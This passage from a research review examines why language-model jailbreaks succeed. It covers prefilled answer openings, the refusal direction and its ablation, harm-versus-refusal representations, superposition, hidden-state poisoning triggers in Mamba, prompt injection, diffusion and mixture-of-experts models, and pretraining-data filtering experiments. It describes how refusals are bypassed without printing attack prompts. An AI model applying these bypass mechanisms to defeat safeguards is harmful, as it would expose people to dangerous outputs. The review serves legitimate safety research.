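As Kwon points out, the supplied opening could not have changed these scores, because this kind of transformer is designed so that each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. The interesting finding is that the models complied even though the harm signal was strong.

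To find where the refusal fails, Kwon added the harm signal back at different points in a window covering the supplied words and the next 18 tokens. Adding it throughout the window raised refusals to 41%, from 7% or less. Adding it only to the first half gave 42%, but the second half alone gave 6%, even at double strength, and the first token alone gave 9%. The response therefore seems to be determined over several early tokens. The added signal only partly restored refusals, and in a related test, random changes of the same size restored them 14% of the time.

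The most useful comparison was with a model that had no safety training. When Kwon stopped the early part of its answer from attending to the supplied opening, the share of harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%. Blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left the share at 64%. Since this model had no safety training to defeat, the opening's effect must come mainly from the ordinary tendency to continue a text the way it began.

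A model could learn the tendency to continue a response the way it began from almost any text, so removing scams and other harmful pages from the corpus is unlikely to eliminate it. The tendency is strong because these models are built to write one token at a time. Yet Qi and colleagues show that training on a few hundred artificial examples of responses that change course can largely override it.

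The model's activations also continue to carry information about harm as it writes a harmful answer, but the model doesn't use that information to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes interrupting a harmful answer partway through with the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. The activations at those tokens distinguished harmful from harmless content, and did so more clearly the longer the answer had run. The ordinary tokens of the answer showed the difference much less clearly.

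Refusals are fragile because the first few tokens of a response largely determine whether the model refuses, so a jailbreak needs to influence only those tokens. This doesn't explain why an emoji or a rare language would influence them.

### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) give the best-known account of what changes before those first tokens. They compared a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, much as Aziz and colleagues later did, and kept the direction that controlled refusal best.

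They did this for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Removing the direction from the activations of Llama 3 8B lowered its refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 1%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. After the removal, most models did about as well as before on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the direction seems to matter much more for refusal than for general ability.

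The result is striking, but it isn't evidence for an architectural explanation. For four of the models, Arditi and colleagues looked for the same direction in the version that had only been pretrained. The direction was already strong for harmful instructions and weak for harmless ones, although a pretrained model doesn't refuse harmful requests. They conclude that safety training repurposes an existing direction.

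This makes sense if the direction originally represented something like harm or danger, which a model would need in order to predict ordinary text. Pretraining would then supply the signal, and post-training would connect it to refusal. But Arditi and colleagues warn that the direction's meaning is unclear and that "refusal direction" only describes what it does. All 13 models were transformers, so the study can't show whether models without attention develop the same signal.

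The study also connects the refusal direction to attention. On Qwen 1.8B, an optimized suffix reduced activity along this direction to about the level for a harmless request, whereas a random suffix of the same length left it high. Attention is computed by many parallel units called heads. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the harmful request, but they shifted to the suffix when it was the optimized one. This suggests that the dominance found by Ben-Tov and colleagues works partly by reducing the input to the refusal direction, although Arditi and colleagues tested only one suffix on one model.

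### Is there really only one direction?

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and other non-compliance, such as declining to help with a crime, admitting to lacking an ability and asking for missing information. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

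Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The model refused more of both harmful and harmless requests, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction was more selective. It nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a core but also have distinct features.

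Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measured how many directions it takes to control refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. One direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and several quite different directions worked equally well. Even five directions together couldn't reliably control refusals of harmless questions, which the researchers produced by instructing the model to refuse everything.

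Both kinds of refusal occur in the same network, so comparing them helps separate the effects of design from those of training. The design evidently allows refusals that no single direction controls. If safety refusals are simpler, the most likely reason is that safety training makes them so, perhaps because one existing signal was enough to meet the training objective. However, results from two fairly small models are weak evidence for a general conclusion, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the more complex kind of refusal is harder to jailbreak.

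### Recognising harm without refusing

If the refusal direction began as a harm signal, a jailbreak might work by hiding the harm from the model. Or the model might recognise the harm and still not refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, at different token positions.

Zhao and colleagues looked at cases where the model mistakenly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the last token of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing tokens, they resembled those for other accepted requests. The first position thus seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model is about to refuse. The directions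 for harmfulness and refusal have little in common, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

One test supports this. The researchers asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. Models usually refuse harmful requests, but here the correct answer to a harmful request was an agreeable word. When the request was harmless, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore changes the model's assessment of harm, but the refusal direction mostly produces words of refusal.

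For some jailbreaks, the refusal signal was weak while the harmfulness signal was still strong. Aziz and colleagues found something similar in rare languages, where models often detected blatant harm but failed to refuse.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) studied 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests in four models. In most of the models, effective jailbreaks consistently lowered the model's internal signal that a request is harmful, but there was no clear relation between how far a jailbreak lowered the signal and how often it worked. If a weaker signal were the whole explanation, larger drops should generally mean more success.

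The disagreement may come partly from where Ball and colleagues measured. They mainly used activations at the tag that closes the user's instruction, and according to Zhao and colleagues, tokens after the request tend to reflect refusal. Some of the fall in "harmfulness" could therefore have been a fall in refusal. Ball and colleagues were aware of this problem and repeated the analysis with activations averaged over all the tokens.

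The two studies also partly agree, since Zhao and colleagues say only that some jailbreaks leave the harm signal largely intact. An emoji, a role play and a string of gibberish probably don't all affect it equally. But different jailbreaks do seem to have something in common. Ball and colleagues computed the average change in activations that each type produces, then subtracted the change for one type while the model processed prompts of other types. The average success rate of jailbreaks that had previously worked fell from 100% to below 14% in every case, and often to almost zero. When they subtracted a random vector of the same size instead, the success rate stayed between 57% and 71%.

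Training can alter the separation between a model's harm and refusal directions. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge in certain layers, particularly late ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and finds the same structure in five model families. The paper introduces a fine-tuning method that ties the directions together in both the prompt and the answer, and reports that this improves safety without a loss of general ability. A model of the same design can therefore have a closer link between recognising harm and refusing it, so the weak link is again a product of training.

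### Superposition

Superposition is more plausibly architectural, because it depends on the size of the network. A feature is something a network represents, such as "this text is in French", and researchers often model it as a direction in the activations. Activations with n dimensions have room for only n directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap.

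Large networks benefit from representing features in overlapping directions because they must distinguish more things than they have dimensions. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 4,096 dimensions at each position but more than 128,000 possible next tokens. The overlap is usually harmless because only a few features are active at once.

When several are active, they interfere. If the directions all have length 1, the network's reading of feature *j* is

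reading of *j* = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i)

where a_j is the feature's true strength, v_j is its direction, and the sum runs over the other features. As a hypothetical example, take a network that stores three or more features in two dimensions. One is "harmful", with direction (1, 0), and another is "game", with direction (−0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is −0.6.

Suppose the model refuses whenever its reading of "harmful" exceeds 0.5. A plainly harmful request has a harmful strength of 1 and a game strength of 0, so the reading is 1 and the model refuses. If someone presents the same request as a game, both strengths are 1. The overlap between the two features then lowers the reading to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the model complies.

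The overlaps don't need to be this large. Twenty other features, each with a strength of 0.5 and an overlap of −0.05, would lower the reading by 0.5. A network can learn to ignore small amounts of interference, but an attacker can look for an input that combines many small amounts.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether interference like this makes networks easier to fool. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They kept the network design fixed and varied the data's sparsity, meaning how often each feature was absent. Sparser data led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to disrupt with small changes to the input. However, vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

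They also trained toy networks to resist such changes, and this reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only this second link, using an indirect measure of superposition. The result was consistent with the one from the toy networks.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) shows how training data determines which features overlap. In small synthetic networks, correlations between features in the data shaped how the network arranged the directions that represent them, and this arrangement predicted which changes to the input would fool the network. Attacks found by a standard search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those the theory predicted. As the arrangements in different networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred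 between them rose from 5% to 98%. Image classifiers also showed the predicted structure.

This mechanism depends on both data and design. The number of dimensions limits how many features a network can store without overlap, while the sparsity and correlations of the data influence how much features overlap and which ones do. Either a wider network or a different corpus might remove a particular weakness, as in the "both needed" pattern. An emoji could interfere with a harm signal even if it never appeared in a scam in the training data, but the text it did appear with would still help determine the direction that represents it.

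Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to create vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Gorton and Lewis suspect that it could be the main cause of vulnerability, but accept that their experiments don't rule out others. Both papers tested only toy networks and image classifiers, and altering an image slightly is different from rewording a request. Neither paper measured refusals, so superposition remains a plausible but untested explanation for jailbreaks.

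## Comparing transformers with other architectures

If attention is the reason jailbreaks work, language models without it should resist them. Several such models exist, so researchers can test this. But most comparisons use whatever models are available, and these differ in training as well as architecture.

### How a state-space model carries context

Instead of looking back at earlier tokens, Mamba, the best-known state-space model, keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it at every token. In simplified form,

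new state = exp(Δ × A) × old state + Δ × B × current token

where A is a learned negative number, and the network computes Δ (always positive) and B from the current token. The first factor determines how much of the old state survives. If A = −1, a Δ of 0.1 preserves about 90% of it, while a Δ of 3 preserves about 5% and gives the current token far more weight. The model can therefore learn to pass over filler and take in important words, but it can't look up anything that has dropped out of the state.

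### Familiar jailbreaks work without attention

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) studied transformers, a state-space model (Falcon-Mamba), a different recurrent design (RWKV-6) and a hybrid of Mamba and attention (Zamba2). The table gives the percentage of answers that a judge model scored as harmful. The last column is for a jailbreak that dictates how the answer begins, similar to one Wei and colleagues tested in 2023.

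| Model | Design | Plain requests | With the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Transformer | 2.5 | 25.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Transformer | 26.5 | 98.0 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | State-space | 10.5 | 98.0 |
| RWKV-6 7B | Recurrent | 3.0 | 47.5 |
| Zamba2 7B | Hybrid | 8.9 | 31.7 |

The two transformers are at opposite ends of the range, so whether a model has attention is a poor predictor of how easily this jailbreak works on it. Role play succeeded on Falcon-Mamba 81.5% of the time and fictional framing 87.0%. The exact figures are uncertain because the jailbreak result for RWKV-6 comes from only 40 requests, and a second judge put Falcon-Mamba's 98% at 78%. But even 78% is far above the rate for plain requests.

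Attention clearly isn't necessary for jailbreaks, but it could still make them somewhat easier or harder. The models come from different developers, with different data and safety training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

### Moving a harm detector between models

Bosco and Srinivasan also tested whether the different designs represent harm in a similar way. They trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful prompts from Llama's activations. It can't work directly on Falcon-Mamba, because the individual values in the two networks' activations don't correspond. The researchers therefore ran the same prompts through both models and looked for the rotation R that best lines up the two sets of activations:

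minimise ‖R X_Llama − X_Mamba‖, subject to RᵀR = I

Each column of X holds a model's activations for one prompt. The condition on R means R can rotate the whole set of activations but can't stretch or bend it.

After the rotation, the Llama detector separated harmful from harmless prompts in Falcon-Mamba almost perfectly. Its score, the probability that it ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one, was 1.00 (chance is 0.5). It did equally well on prompts with matched wording and length, on which a detector using only surface features scored 0.54.

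A harder test held out one category of harm at a time and measured performance on it. Across eight categories, the transferred detector averaged 0.95, the same as a detector trained on Falcon-Mamba itself. In the hardest category, the transferred detector scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own scored 0.78. This shared weakness is better evidence of a shared representation than the perfect scores.

In thousands of dimensions, a rotation can turn any one direction onto any other, so Bosco and Srinivasan go too far when they argue that it has no freedom to invent a harm signal in the second model. Their controls are more convincing. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, pairing Llama's activations for one prompt with Falcon-Mamba's for another, the score fell to 0.33. The result means that the two networks separate harmful from harmless prompts in similar ways, including for kinds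 of harm that the fitting left out, though it doesn't show that they work alike throughout.

In causal tests, interfering with the transferred refusal direction weakened refusals in the models without attention more than interfering with a random direction did. The link was weaker in RWKV-6, where interfering with a random direction raised the share of harmful answers from 3% to 32%. Only one safety-trained version of RWKV-6 is available to test, so it is hard to know whether the weaker link comes from the architecture or from that particular model.

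Falcon-Mamba has a component that transformers lack, a value Δ that controls how much each token changes the state. A detector could recognise harm from Δ with a score of 0.95, but holding Δ constant left refusals unchanged. So Δ carries information about harm but doesn't seem to control refusal.

### A weakness that does depend on the design

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a weakness specific to one architecture. It compares Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size. Both models were trained on the Pile, a public text corpus, and neither had any post-training, so this comparison is much better matched than the ones above.

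Each prompt contained the abstract of a scientific paper, then a short trigger phrase, then six unrelated abstracts, and finally true-or-false questions about the first abstract. The score was

score = (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5

with negative values set to zero, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1. Averaged over seven triggers, Mamba's score fell by 62%, from 0.242 to about 0.09. Pythia's didn't fall, and even rose slightly.

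Mamba's state update rule explains this, because certain tokens make the model keep little of the old state and write a lot of new content into it. If each token in a six-token trigger preserved half of the old state, about 1.6% (0.5⁶) would remain. A transformer given the same text could still attend to the tokens before the trigger, but Mamba keeps only the state.

The triggers don't seem to work only because the model follows an instruction to forget. One trigger with harmless content lowered Mamba's accuracy by 5.4 points, compared with 7.5 for a nearly identical one that mentioned deletion. But the proposed mechanism is incomplete, because what happens in the middle layers also matters. Le Mercier and colleagues used a computer search to find triggers that overwrite the state in Mamba's first layer as fully as possible, and most of these did less damage than the ordinary phrases.

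Mamba's accuracy fell from about 62% to about 55%, so the 62% drop sounds larger than it is. Five of the seven triggers had a statistically significant effect, and the other two had little or none.

Without a trigger, Pythia answered only about 52% of the questions correctly, barely better than guessing, so a trigger could have erased its memory without visibly lowering its score. To answer this objection, Le Mercier and colleagues added SmolLM3-3B, a transformer that scored 1.00 without triggers and averaged 0.998 with them. But SmolLM3 has had instruction training and isn't matched to Mamba in other ways. Jamba, a far larger hybrid in which seven-eighths of the blocks are Mamba blocks, was also nearly perfect with and without the triggers. Its attention layers may have protected it, or the test may be too easy to reveal damage in a capable model, in which case SmolLM3's result is weak evidence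 about attention too.

Le Mercier and colleagues accept that their claim about architecture depends more on the mechanism than on this comparison. They say that no open Mamba model of comparable size has had instruction training. The larger Falcon-Mamba would be an obvious model to test. The newer Mamba-2 makes the comparison less clear, since its score rose with some of the seven triggers and fell with others, although a targeted search found triggers that reduced it to zero.

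A more basic limit is that the test measures forgetting, not compliance with harmful requests. Neither Mamba-2.8b nor Pythia-2.8b has learned to refuse such requests, so the test can't show either model losing that behavior. Forgetting could matter for safety if a model lost track of rules stated earlier in a conversation, a risk that the paper raises but doesn't measure. But refusals learned in post-training are stored in the weights, which don't change when the state is overwritten.

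The paper's closest equivalent to a safety test is on prompt injection, in which text inside a document diverts the model from its task. Adding trigger-like phrases raised the success rate of these attacks on Jamba from 49% to 74%. The same phrases raised the rate from 40% to 51% on the smaller of two Llama transformers and lowered it from 27% to 17% on the larger. The results are consistent with a special weakness in Mamba-based models, but three models are too few to be sure, especially since the two transformers reacted in opposite ways.

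### Models that don't write from left to right

Most diffusion language models are transformers and so use attention, but they don't write one token after another. A typical one starts with an answer of all blanks, predicts all the missing tokens at once, and fills them in over a series of steps. If refusals are fragile because the first few words commit the model to an answer, this design might make them more robust.

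He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, found some evidence that diffusion models resist some jailbreaks better. A computer-optimized jailbreak succeeded 16% of the time on the diffusion model LLaDA-1.5, while other researchers had reported about 50% for Llama 3 8B. LLaDA sometimes produced agreeable words in early steps, then replaced them with a refusal. The team made it fill in its answer from left to right for this test, so the order of writing can't explain the difference, but the chance to revise might.

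Other familiar jailbreaks also succeeded less often on diffusion models than on GPT-4o, but the diffusion models may not have refused more often. With one automated method, 65% of the original LLaDA's answers contained no stock refusal phrase, but a stricter judge counted only 8% as harmful, compared with 22% for plain requests. The jailbreak seems to have produced many answers that neither refused nor helped, which could reflect the limits of a fairly small model rather than the safety of its design.

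The protection also disappeared when He and colleagues placed requests inside a larger, harmless-looking task. These attacks succeeded 87% of the time on LLaDA-1.5, though only 33% on Dream, another diffusion model. An earlier paper, *The Devil behind the mask* (2025), found that four diffusion models were about as resistant to two familiar jailbreaks as two ordinary language models. None of these comparisons matched the models' data or safety training.

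Diffusion models look fairly similar to autoregressive models inside. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found that a single direction largely controls refusal in diffusion models too, and that in a model trained on English and Chinese, the direction from one language works in the other. The refusal direction didn't work when copied directly into Llama. This doesn't contradict Bosco and Srinivasan, who lined up the two models' activations before transferring anything between them.

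The diffusion design does change when the refusal signal appears. In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the ratio of the probability of refusal words to that of compliant words while the answer was still entirely blank. In three models, the ratio was higher for a harmful prompt than for a harmless one 86% to 90% of the time. The design also has its own weakness, because attention runs in both directions and a word fixed anywhere in the answer can influence all the remaining blanks, including those before it.

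### Models made of experts

Mixture-of-experts models are more important in practice. According to *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS, Llama 4, Qwen3.5 and many other widely used models use this design. The design keeps attention but replaces some feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, with many parallel "experts". A small component called a router picks a few experts for each token. Some models also have shared experts that process every token.

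These layers are a sensible place to look for refusal. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that in ordinary transformers, transplanting feed-forward weights from a safer model restored far more refusals than transplanting attention weights did.

Splitting the layers into experts gives no obvious protection. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three known jailbreaks, chosen partly because they worked well on mixture-of-experts models. Between 10% and 47% of answers were harmless for OLMoE, a small open model, and between 4% and 9% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

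In mixture-of-experts models, refusal can depend heavily on a few experts. *SAFEx* (2025) reports that disabling 12 of the 6,144 experts in a Qwen3 model lowered its refusal rate by 22%, and that jailbreaks shift which experts are active. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *RASET* that routing mostly follows the topic of a request and changes much less with whether the model refuses. A jailbreak that turns a request into a story also changes its apparent topic, so the shift in experts may be a side effect rather than the reason the jailbreak works.

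The effect of routing is clearer when developers try to repair a model. Liang and colleagues gave OLMoE ordinary safety training, after which it gave harmless answers to 99% or 100% of prompts on the three jailbreaks. They then made the trained model use the experts the original model would have chosen while it read each prompt, and the rate fell to between 54% and 61%. The training had worked partly by sending jailbreaks to different experts, without fixing the original ones.

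This problem can occur only in a model with a router, and even there it is avoidable. When Liang and colleagues trained the relevant experts directly, the rate stayed at 94% to 96% after the same intervention. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because it had changed the routing much less, so restoring the old routing disturbed the model less.

### Shared weaknesses can have several causes

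The weaknesses that look specific to one design involve how a model stores or routes information, such as Mamba's overwritten state or the unrepaired experts. Vulnerability to role play, fictional framing and dictated openings looks shared, since it appears in models with and without attention. Training data is a plausible but unproven explanation for the shared weaknesses, especially since Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that different architectures learn similar things from the same text.

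Llama, Falcon-Mamba and RWKV-6 have much more in common than training on web text. All three learned to predict the next token, and they write one token at a time, so the opening words of an answer can commit any of them to continuing in the same way. Their safety training was probably similar too, which would leave similar gaps in coverage. Each model is also a stack of layers that add their outputs to a running total, and replacing attention doesn't change that structure.

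Diffusion models lack one of these common factors, because they learn to fill in blanks instead of predicting the next token. Jailbreaks still work on them, which is evidence against next-token prediction being the only cause. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of the training corpus from those of safety training.

The two main studies also leave different gaps. Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b share a corpus but have no safety training, while Falcon-Mamba and Llama have safety training but different corpora. Giving Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b identical safety training would show whether replacing attention changes how easily models with the same corpus can be jailbroken. To test whether the corpus itself matters, researchers have to pretrain again on different text.

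## Experiments that change the pretraining data

Several teams have pretrained language models on text they altered by removing harmful material, adding more of it, changing when it appears, or planting trigger phrases. Their results deserve more weight than any count of what appears beside an emoji in C4, because changing a suspected cause can show whether it is a real one.

However, none of the teams changed the contexts in which emojis appear, and only some tested jailbreaks. Pretraining is expensive, so they used models with at most 13 billion weights, and often only 1 or 2 billion. The results may not carry over to leading chatbots.

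### Filtering out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build models with too little knowledge of biology to help anyone make a biological weapon. They pretrained transformers with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data.

To build the filter, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. The strictest version discarded every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the last stage of pretraining. The classifier increased the computation used for training by less than 1%.

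The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered model on risky biology and about the same on other subjects. On four-option questions about risky biology, where guessing would give 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and the mildly filtered one 33.9%. On a general knowledge test, they scored 45.7% and 44.7%, respectively.

This ignorance was also hard to reverse. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added in post-training. The filtered models still substantially resisted retraining after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of risky biology. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), later work found that filtering lowers performance on the removed subject more in larger models, at least up to 1.8 billion weights.

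This is strong evidence that the corpus determines what a model learns, but it isn't evidence about jailbreaks, because the filtered models were not chatbots and had no refusals to bypass. They answered dangerous questions badly because they hadn't learned the answers. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it to answer well.

### Filtering out toxic text

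Removing generally harmful text has worked much less well. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web pages from 0 (safest) to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different mixtures. After the same post-training, which included examples of refusals, every model nearly always refused plain harmful requests.

To test how robust these refusals were, the team trained the models further on school maths problems. Even harmless training like this tends to weaken refusals. The table shows how often the models then complied with plain harmful requests.

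| Pretraining data | Harmful requests complied with (%) |
|---|---|
| All the text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| Safest text, plus rewritten versions of less safe text | 33.6 |
| The same, plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1 |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0 |

Keeping only the safest text made the model 5 points worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. This is possible, but a difference this small could also be chance variation between pretraining runs, so the safer conclusion is that filtering didn't help.

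The improvements came from adding text. The rewritten pages kept the facts but explained the dangers, and the refusals were dialogues in which an assistant turns down a harmful request and gives a reason. The moral education text covered the same points in articles. For the final version of the model, the team also marked harmful passages with a special token during pretraining, then steered the model's answers away from text likely to be followed by that token. This reduced the figure to 8.4%.

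These gains show that pretraining data can make refusals more durable. They don't show that contamination had weakened refusals, because the extra text taught the model when and why to refuse, as safety training does. The coverage account therefore explains the result at least as well, because the model saw safety material in more forms and over a longer period.

The team tested the models with plain requests. O'Brien and colleagues later tried jailbreaks on two of them, one pretrained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They used 250 harmful requests and had GPT-4o score the answers with a modified StrongREJECT rubric. Both models were fairly resistant to optimized suffixes, but the filtered model and its variants were, on average, substantially more vulnerable to prompts that begin with examples of harmful requests and answers. Filtering gave only slight protection against further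 training on harmful examples.

This experiment seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing whether removing harmful text prevents jailbreaks, and it found no general benefit. But a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful requests protected both models.

The test compared only two small models, so chance differences between pretraining runs could have affected the result. Even the "unfiltered" corpus was unusually clean, consisting largely of web pages selected for educational value, along with programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. It presumably contains few adverts for pirated films or miracle pills, so the test provides little evidence about what would happen if a developer removed the spam that surrounds some emojis.

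### Why knowledge and willingness respond differently

O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. A fact about modifying a virus may appear in only a few documents. If a developer removes them all, the model can learn the fact only by working it out.

A model can learn from recipe sites, programming forums and exam papers that answers follow questions, and post-training then strongly reinforces the tendency to answer. Because this tendency doesn't depend on any particular set of documents, removing every harmful page from the pretraining data leaves it almost intact. A jailbreak only has to prevent the refusal, and the model will then answer as it would any other question.

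Filtering might even make refusal harder, because a model has to recognise harm in order to refuse it. Maini and colleagues suggest something like this, as do the researchers who ran the toxic-text experiment described below. It would explain why filtering works for biology and not for compliance. A model can't give a dangerous answer without the facts, but if it has them and doesn't recognise the danger, it may well give one.

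The line between knowledge and willingness isn't always clear, because a model can sometimes reconstruct what a filter removed. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using invented facts about drugs. A fact can run forwards, from a drug to its effect, or in reverse, from an effect to a drug that causes it. The reverse form is dangerous when the effect is harmful, because someone could use it to choose a drug to injure a person. They treat the forward form as safe even for harmful effects, because patients need to know about side effects.

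The researchers pretrained a model with 135 million weights on these facts, leaving out every dangerous reversal. They then trained it to refuse requests for harmful drugs, and it refused them when asked directly. But when they supplied the first word of the answer, the model gave a dangerous answer 30.6% of the time. After further training on harmless examples, this rose to 43.2%.

The training data did not include the dangerous statements, but the model could derive them because it had learned which drugs cause harmful effects and, from examples with safe effects, how to reverse facts. When the researchers also removed all mention of harmful effects, both figures fell close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

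This helps explain the success of the biology filter, which removed almost all text that resembled the subject, not just instructions for causing harm. The same approach would be much harder to apply to fraud or violence. News reports, court records and crime novels describe how people commit fraud, and a model trained without that text would be worse at many legitimate tasks.

*Beyond Safe Data* instead proposes adding a verdict after each short stretch of training text, stating whether that stretch was safe. In the artificial world, this lowered the two figures to 7.6% and 2.2%, while accuracy on safe questions was 75.0%.

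The researchers also pretrained a model with 1.7 billion weights in this way, on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. It resisted both optimized suffixes and prefilled openings better than a standard model of the same size and the safety-pretrained model that Maini and colleagues released. But the method also changes post-training, and the finished model writes verdicts into its own answers and stops after an "unsafe" one. Some of the improvement could therefore come from these verdicts rather than from pretraining.

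### Adding toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that adding harmful text to the pretraining corpus can make a model easier to control. They pretrained models with about 1 billion weights on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, while the amount of C4 stayed at about 20 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture.

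The idea came from superposition, the overlap between features in a network. In a toy transformer, the researchers measured how much each feature overlaps with its closest neighbour:

entanglement of feature *i* = largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other features *j*

Here v_i and v_j are the features' directions, each with length 1. A value of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means it lies along the same line as another. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones, and the difference shrank as the rare features became more frequent.

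By analogy, a model trained on very little toxic text might represent toxicity in a direction that it also uses for other concepts. Suppressing toxicity would then disturb those concepts. With more toxic text, the direction should be more distinct and easier to suppress.

Results from the larger models gave some support to this idea. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activations of individual attention heads. When 4chan text made up 25% of the pretraining data, the classifiers' average accuracy was only about 1 point higher than with none, but more heads yielded highly accurate classifiers.

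The effect on the models' output was much larger. The table gives average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for continuations of prompts from a standard test set. Steering means shifting the model's activations away from toxicity while it generates text.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
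| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model pretrained with 4chan text was more toxic than the model pretrained on C4 alone before treatment, but less toxic after any of the treatments. The advantage was small for supervised fine-tuning and large for preference tuning and steering. Weak steering is a fairer comparison than strong steering because it barely affected either model's ability to predict ordinary text. Strong steering damaged that ability in both models, and more so in the one with 4chan text.

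With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the pretraining data. It rose beyond that share but stayed below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues don't present 10% as a general recommendation, and the best share could easily differ for a larger model or another kind of harmful text.

They also attacked four versions of the model with optimized suffixes, using 200 harmful requests from AdvBench. Without steering, the attack success rate was 80% for the clean model and 82% for the one with 10% 4chan text. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. The gap under strong steering is only 15 requests, which could be due to chance. It might also arise because steering damaged the model with 4chan text more, and a less capable model gives fewer useful answers. The models also don't seem to have had refusal training, so the results are better evidence about steering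 than about jailbreaks.

Still, a large amount of toxic text in the pretraining data didn't make the attacks noticeably more successful. This counts against the simplest version of the contamination hypothesis, that more harmful text weakens safeguards. It also strengthens the earlier objection that an emoji's harmful association should, if anything, make a refusal more likely.

The experiment with 4chan data doesn't settle the question for emojis, because 4chan insults are very different from scammers' sales pitches, and nobody has run the experiment with spam.

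### Changing the end of pretraining

The timing of the text can matter as well as the amount. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took one partly trained model, an OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights that had processed 49 billion tokens. From this point they created six branches and trained each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text:

- ordinary web text
- web text selected by a different filter
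- discussions of values and of how AI should behave
- safety text
- mathematics
- synthetic educational text

All six branches then received identical supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals. At this stage they refused harmful requests about equally often. Next came preference tuning aimed at general helpfulness, which made all of them refuse less. Lu and colleagues call this loss erosion and measure it as

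erosion = refusal rate before preference tuning − refusal rate after it

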